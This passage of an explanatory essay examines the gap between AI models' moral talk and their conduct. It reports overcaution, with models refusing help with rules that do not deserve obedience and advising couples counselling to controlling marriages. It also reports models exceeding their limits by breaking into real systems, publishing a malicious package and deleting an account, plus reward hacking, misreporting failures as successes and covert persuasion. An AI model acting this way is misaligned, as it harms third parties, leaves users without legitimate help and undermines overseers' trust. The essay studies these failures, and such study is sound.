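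Results with other training materials are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents persisted through later training by reward. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI calls these early negative results. They are compatible with the result about advice, since describing a good character is different from working through someone's problem. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

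Training on the constitution also led models to give different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". They found some of this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may describe Claude's values fluently without treating them as its own, much as an atheist can explain why a Catholic gives something up for Lent.

### Stated values and real targets

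In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

One of the models, an internal research model, lost access to its target when that machine shut down automatically. It concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica and broke into neighbouring systems. Investigators later paused copies of its transcript and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases but then carried on in 210 of those, usually either arguing that the target was simulated or limiting what it would do. The model could continue without abandoning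 its stated principle by changing its view of the facts. A written dilemma can't detect this fault because it supplies the facts.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It noticed that the site "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step it reasoned that uploading the package to the real site would not be okay. Then it decided that the site was probably simulated and continued. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

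Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output separately, they judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. The investigators then returned to the point where the model had committed to the plan and gave it stronger evidence. This raised how often Mythos 5 mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not make it less likely to go ahead.

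This looks like a lack of motivation. The model recognized that the act would be wrong if the target was real, but evidence that it might be real didn't change its behavior. It abandoned its original route when told outright that the site was on the public internet, so it wasn't wholly indifferent, although in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated site to use instead. Its own recent actions also made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

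Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It assumed that a real company with nearly the same name as a fictional one was part of the exercise, even though it knew the company was real. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. When investigators replayed key moments, it questioned in only 1.5% of runs whether it had permission. But when they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

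| Change to the transcript | Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message to the model forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 mainly lacked moral perception, since it had the concept of permission and generally respected a refusal but didn't recognize that it should ask. Kilov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when models had to pick out what mattered from a cluttered story. The experiment with Opus 4.7 isn't decisive, because a notice forbidding access contains an order as well as a fact. A competent person also wouldn't need a notice to know that deleting a stranger's account requires permission.

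Narrow training may have contributed to these failures. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and couldn't be solved within its limits. The company couldn't identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning in a separate test. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly saying that the situation was simulated, so their scores are harder to interpret.

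The gap between moral talk and conduct also appears in less dramatic work. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that AIs often reviewed straightforward work reasonably well when asked to be critical. But when they arranged reviews themselves, they sometimes gave the reviewers instructions that led to softer criticism. They also sometimes wrote reports that made failures look like successes. These are one user's observations, without rates. If they are typical, models can see faults and still play them down, so the problem is probably not that they fail to notice them. People also talk well and act badly, but a model may do so because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful.

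### Cheating in company

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on teams of agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so they didn't need moral perception to spot the rule. An agent cheated if it made its code produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

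Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in this record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents who saw the record might have cheated because they inferred that cheating was allowed, or because they learned how to do it. To separate these explanations, Vaid gave some agents working alone only a message that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. They saw no example of a cheat, but 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message. Apparent permission therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents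 who then saw one cheated.

These agents mostly lacked the motivation to follow the rule. They could see it and had an honest way out, but a sign that cheating was accepted was enough to outweigh both. A teammate's warning could help if it came early. When a teammate said in the group chat that the test was faulty and that cheating broke the rules, 20% cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. The agents picked up their group's habits from a shared file, much as Collins says people do by spending time with a group. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but the rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

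Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so copying isn't inevitable. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. But he also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so good conduct in one set-up may not carry over to another. He did not ask the agents whether they thought cheating was wrong, so their talk and conduct can't be compared directly.

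### Norms that nobody has put into words

Some conduct depends on seeing what is going on. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this with 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to choose what the person with the camera should do next and the best reason for it. The right answer is to reach dry ground first, because going straight in to help may leave both of them stuck.

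People chose both the right action and the right reason 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models tested are now old, so the score no longer shows what models can do, but the reasons for their errors are still useful to know. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the video.

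That would point to missing moral perception, but the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. A person with excellent manners might make the same mistake because of poor eyesight. The low scores also partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers removed those that models could answer without the video.

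Narrow training probably played a part too. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o five solved examples from similar situations, its score rose from 40% to 49%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41%. GPT-4o could evidently use a relevant norm that it had failed to apply without help. Zhu and Lazar found that even small models could list most of the considerations in a dilemma, but somebody had already described the situation in words. Models in the video test also only choose answers and don't act, so the test measures whether they know what to do, not whether they would do it.

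### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could use cases like Nadia's to distinguish missing perception, missing motivation and narrow training. They would write a few hundred, each involving a private fact that would make a task easier if the model revealed it. Half the emails would include a remark that the fact is private, without telling the model what to do. The researchers would also vary the stakes, so that keeping the secret would risk losing the client in half the cases and risk little in the rest. Finally, they would have the model either handle the email itself or draft the same reply for a user in an ordinary chat. Because the required reply would be identical, any difference between the two would come from the setting.

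| What the model does | Likeliest cause of the disclosure |
|---|---|
| Reveals the secret without the remark, but keeps it with the remark, even at a high cost | Missing moral perception |
| Reveals the secret despite the remark when keeping it is costly | Missing motivation |
| Keeps the secret in chat but reveals it when handling email | Narrow training |

A remark about privacy might also hint at what the researchers want, so they should repeat the experiment while suppressing the model's internal signals that it may be in a test, as Lindsey's team did. They could also look for an internal signal that tracks confidentiality and check whether it was active when the model revealed the secret to the client. If it was, the model had probably represented the information as private and revealed it anyway.

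If narrow training turned out to be the cause, the researchers could train one copy of the model to advise users about keeping friends' secrets and another to give equally careful advice about gardening. Neither copy's training would include office email. If only the copy trained to advise about secrets stopped telling the client about Nadia's illness, it would have learned from moral talk how to act in a setting where it had never practised.

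## Whether advising and judging require only interactional expertise

Some jobs consist mostly of talking and judging, so a model that talks well but acts badly might still be good at them. Hospitals employ ethics consultants who never treat patients, and judges sentence burglars without having committed burglary themselves. Similarly, Collins and Evans think that managers of large technical projects rely mainly on interactional expertise, and that grant reviewers, committee members and coaches who never played their sport rely on it too.

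### Referred expertise

The director of a big scientific project has to make technical decisions about sciences in which she has never done research, and the scientists in those fields have to respect her decisions. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) discuss this problem through interviews with two directors. They conclude that directors combine interactional expertise in the new field with referred expertise, experience carried over from a field where they did contribute. For example, a former particle physicist who runs a gravitational-wave project may never have hung a mirror, but in his old field he has seen a prototype work on the bench and fail at full size.

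Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, divide referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is technical skill that a manager brings from an old field to a new one. It requires interactional expertise in the new field, because the manager has to see where the skill applies. Referred discrimination is judgement general enough to need no interactional expertise in the new field. For example, a manager who sees a team keep moving its deadline might suspect that the team doesn't understand its problem.

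Collins and Evans find it unclear whether managers are interactional experts or contributory experts using referred expertise, and they don't think the distinction matters much. It matters a great deal for a language model, however. If managers judge well partly because they once did research elsewhere, their success doesn't show that interactional expertise alone would be enough. Grant reviewers raise the same problem, since they usually do research in a neighbouring field. A coach who never played is a better example of interactional expertise alone, although he has probably competed at something. The unmarried priest's memories of his own family are also referred expertise, and a model that has just finished training on text has nothing equivalent.

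### The argument applied to ethics

Extended to ethics, the argument runs as follows:

1. Clinical ethics consultants, members of ethics committees, priests who counsel couples, and judges do their work by talking and judging.
2. Interactional expertise is enough for talking and judging well.
3. So a system with interactional expertise in moral life could do their work.

Clinical ethics consultation is the best test, because its purpose is to help other people decide. To be accredited, American hospitals must have some way of dealing with ethical concerns. Most have a committee, and many large hospitals also have consultants whom staff can call. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe two typical calls. In one, a man of 45 has refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg, and is now so ill that no one can be sure he is able to decide for himself. His wife begs the surgeon to operate, while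 his son says his father would rather "die with his boots on". In the other, a woman of 60 asks to stop kidney dialysis, which would lead to her death. Her doctor considers this a request for suicide and refuses. He treats her growing agitation with Haldol, an antipsychotic drug, but she still physically resists, and a nurse calls the consultant anonymously.

A model could do much of the consultant's work. It could explain to the doctor why many people distinguish refusing treatment from suicide, and it could list what the surgeon should ask the wife and son. But in the dialysis case, the most important evidence is easy to leave out of a written request for advice. What the doctor calls agitation may be the patient's only remaining way to refuse, and the nurse's anonymity suggests that staff are afraid to contradict the doctor. A good model would probably draw both conclusions from the description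 above. It could hardly do so from the doctor's own description, since he sees only agitation and doesn't know who called. A human consultant can go to the ward, sit with the patient and talk to the nurses. A consultant who read only the doctor's note would do no better than the model, so noticing what nobody has said depends on access as well as skill.

Watson and Guidry-Grimes also ask whether consultants should recommend a decision or only clarify the values in conflict. Clarifying seems safer for a model, though an adviser who chooses which values to mention already influences the decision.

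Judges work by talking too, but a judge's words can send a man to prison only because of the judge's office. A bystander wouldn't have that power, however skilled at judging. Collins, Evans and Weinel make a related distinction between the technical and political phases of a public decision. People earn a say in the technical phase by knowing the subject, and in the political phase by having a stake in the outcome. How long the man with gangrene would live without surgery is a technical question. Whether he wants to live with one leg is for him to say, and even an adviser who understood such lives perfectly wouldn't be entitled to answer for him. So even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that a system could do the work well, not that anyone should give it the authority to decide.

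### Advice about leaving and advice about rules

The premise that interactional expertise is enough for good judgement is hard to test without an agreed standard of good advice. One solution is to use a community with strong views on what counts as good. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) uses r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers advise one another and vote on the answers. Van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts to four models and compared each reply with the highest-voted comment that met his criteria.

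In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano described "a really challenging dynamic" and suggested couples counselling. Across the posts, the models used words such as "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did but were much less likely to advise leaving. Van Nuenen's title describes this pattern, in which a model identifies harm but does not give the person permission to act.

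He measured it by counting words:

leave ratio = leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

Leave words include "divorce" and "walk away", and stay words include "communicate" and "forgive". The table compares all the posts with a subset of 153 posts on which at least 70% of the substantial comments used leave words.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, near-unanimous posts |
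|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Van Nuenen points out that the gap is widest where the forum is most certain, and he infers that the models cap their advice however clear the case is. His figures support a weaker conclusion, that the models start out more cautious but respond to clear cases in roughly the same proportion as the forum. On the near-unanimous posts, the models' ratios rose by 40% to 70% and the forum's by 50%. The forum's ratio was also bound to be high on these posts, because he selected them for their commenters' talk of leaving.

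The forum isn't always right either. Its voting system rewards certainty, and van Nuenen notes that commenters can't know what a poster has left out or whether she has anywhere to go. Still, couples counselling is poor advice for a woman whose husband times her shopping, because it treats his control over her as a problem they share. When van Nuenen asked the models to answer as a commenter would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, so some of their caution was a default rather than an inability. He chose all four models partly for their low cost, and the leading models may give better advice.

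Models also often refuse to help people get around rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests to evade rules that didn't deserve obedience, for instance because they were unjust, came from a body with no authority to impose them, or warranted an exception in the user's case. In 19,430 tests, models gave usable help 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for control cases, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But they refused 59.6% of the time even when the request raised no separate safety concern. Seth Lazar, who worked on the study, suggests in his Cosmos Institute essay that training models to obey rules has the side effect of making them insist that users obey rules too.

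Some of these refusals may be sensible, since a model can't check whether a rule is as unjust as the user says, and sending someone to a lawyer can be good advice. But people who know a practice from the inside know which of its rules nobody enforces. A nurse knows that visiting ends at eight, and also that no one sends a dying man's wife home. An adviser who only quoted the posted hours would miss this. The difference between 24.6% and 4.2% suggests that models have some of this understanding and that their training often stops them from using it. If so, developers could correct the fault, but a company's policy also partly determines how bold the advice is.

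### Hearing one side

A priest who has met both partners can allow for what each leaves out, but a chatbot usually gets only one partner's account. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts on a conflict mostly stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but were highly sensitive to changes in point of view. Two sisters who each described the same quarrel might therefore both be told they were right. People are also inclined to believe the side they hear, which is why courts listen to both. A model could ask one sister for the other's version, but she may not be able to give it fairly.

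Models also adapt to the person they are advising. In the donation experiment in Maier and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked the model, ChatGPT-5.5, to make the decision itself, it gave the charity everything in all 20 trials. The donations it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

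Accommodating the user isn't necessarily a fault, because advice to someone with rent to pay should differ from what the adviser would do with money to spare. The researchers could test whether the model was responding to users' circumstances by comparing its advice to people with similar incomes but different initial plans. If the advice followed their plans, the model would just be agreeing with them.

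### Answering for the advice

Collins, Evans and Weinel say that purely interactional experts rarely contribute to technical decisions, because people want someone to be accountable for those decisions. They add that in many circumstances such an expert should not have the power that goes with a professional's responsibility. Collins imagines a possible exception, in which gravitational waves cause cancer in people who live near power lines. An outsider fluent in the physics might then deserve more influence than usual, because he could draw attention to doubts that the physicists had agreed to disregard. Ethics consultants are similarly useful because they haven't grown used to a ward's habits and can question them.

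How much accountability matters depends on the role. A doctor who follows a consultant's recommendation is still responsible for what she does, so somebody would answer for the decision if a model replaced the consultant, but not if it replaced a judge. Taking advice also doesn't seem to be much of an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), some participants read advice from a person or from GPT-4 before making a selfish or generous choice, and others then decided whether to punish them. Maier and colleagues report that the source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed but not how much others would pay to punish their selfishness.

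An adviser should also have to answer for bad advice. If surgeons removed the man's leg against his will because a consultant misread the family, he might want her to face him and explain. A hospital that used a model could pay him compensation, but nobody would have to live with having given the advice. The prospect of facing a patient also makes a consultant careful. Developers risk lawsuits and bad publicity instead, and van Nuenen suspects that corporate caution helps explain why models tell so few people to leave.

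### How advice from models changes people

The first experiments on this used a very weak adviser. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, they report showing one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged a runaway-trolley dilemma. People's judgements followed the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The advice reversed the majority view on whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

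When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. Many of them must have been wrong, because the judgements they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. The analysis covered only the 767 people who correctly remembered both the advice and its source, so it left out those who paid least attention and probably overstates the effect of the advice on people in general.

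Ikeda (2024) found in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* that the chatbot's advice had much the same influence as an expert's, though not on every decision. People with a greater fear of being wrong were more easily swayed by advice from either source, but trust in AI made no difference to how easily people were swayed.

More recent experiments let people argue with the model. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with one that wasn't. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realise this chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. *Large Language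 Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's objections.

When Maier and colleagues used real money, people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of a few pounds. The model also mostly endorsed what people already intended, whereas the chatbots in the other experiments pushed for a conclusion. Models that push for a conclusion can evidently change what people think about hypothetical cases, but there is less evidence that they change what people do. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships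 after talking to it for 20 minutes. But these were self-reports, and professors' self-reports about how they answered email proved unreliable.

Advice can also change the practice it is about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some longer than 200 exchanges, in which users asked an AI whether their spending, dating or drug use was acceptable and often adopted its moral language and rules as their own standards. Collins and Evans think interactional experts depend on practitioners' talk to keep their understanding up to date. If people learn from chatbots how to talk about their marriages, and developers train later models on that talk, those models will learn partly from earlier ones. Priests have also shaped how Catholics talk about marriage, but there were many thousands of priests, and they differed from one another. A few models now advise enormous numbers of people,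 and van Nuenen worries that their averaged style will gradually displace local ways of judging.

### Verdicts and reasons

An obvious remedy is for models to give reasons, so that people can judge the advice for themselves. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether reasons make a difference, using two of ChatGPT's old answers (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). They removed the arguments from some copies and told half the participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis thought it right to push the man off the footbridge.

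| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice because it gives them an easy way out. However, *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. The two findings are compatible, since people may assume that advice given without reasons has decent ones behind it. Adding ordinary reasons would then change little, while a bad reason would alert them that something is wrong.

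If that is right, reasons are valuable mainly because they let people reject bad advice. A doctor who is told only to "continue the dialysis" has nothing to examine. If the advice includes the reason that the patient is too confused to refuse, a nurse can reply that the patient has asked to stop on every clear morning for a month. Reasons also give the doctor a chance to understand the case, which a verdict alone seldom does. But a model can produce a plausible argument for almost any conclusion, as early ChatGPT did for and against the same sacrifice, so a good argument from a model is weak evidence that its conclusion is right. It helps to ask the model for the best case against its advice.

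### When to defer, and to which adviser

David Enoch argues that deferring to others on moral questions can reduce the risk of wronging someone. His argument applies to deferring to a model as well as to a person, whatever is wrong with relying on moral testimony in general. But it is hard to know whether the model is more likely to be right than the user. Nobody has measured how often models are right about the kinds of moral questions people bring to them, partly because people agree so little on the answers.

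Deference is most reasonable when a person has grounds to distrust her own judgement and could undo a mistake. Suppose a woman is furious with her brother and wants to exclude him from decisions about their father's care. If a model advises her to wait a week before writing to him, she can sensibly wait even if she isn't convinced. She shouldn't move her father's savings to where her brother can't access them just because a model advises it, since that would be harder to reverse and the model has only her account.

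She also has to decide whether this model is worth listening to. Collins, Evans and Weinel list several ways outsiders judge experts, and consider everyday impressions of an expert's manner too unreliable to count. Manner is an even worse guide to a chatbot, because developers train it to please. Maier and colleagues found that people thought both human and model advisers less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them. An adviser's record is a better guide. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in England distrusted its official reassurances because they knew it had not been fully open before, and they didn't need to understand reactors for that.

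Collins and Evans also describe technical connoisseurship, the ability to judge work that one can't do. A householder who has never laid a tile can often see that someone has laid one badly. Such judgment should be easier in ethics than in most fields, since nearly everyone has some moral expertise. A nurse could describe a difficult case from her own ward, leave out how it ended, and see whether the model's questions cover what turned out to matter. The woman who is angry with her brother could start a new conversation, describe the quarrel as he would, and see whether the advice changes.

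Such checks can expose an adviser that is inattentive or takes the side of whoever is typing. They won't reveal a blind spot that the user shares with the model. Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, could test a model on every case he remembers and still be satisfied with one that misses the same things he misses. He would do better to ask the women he works with to test it.
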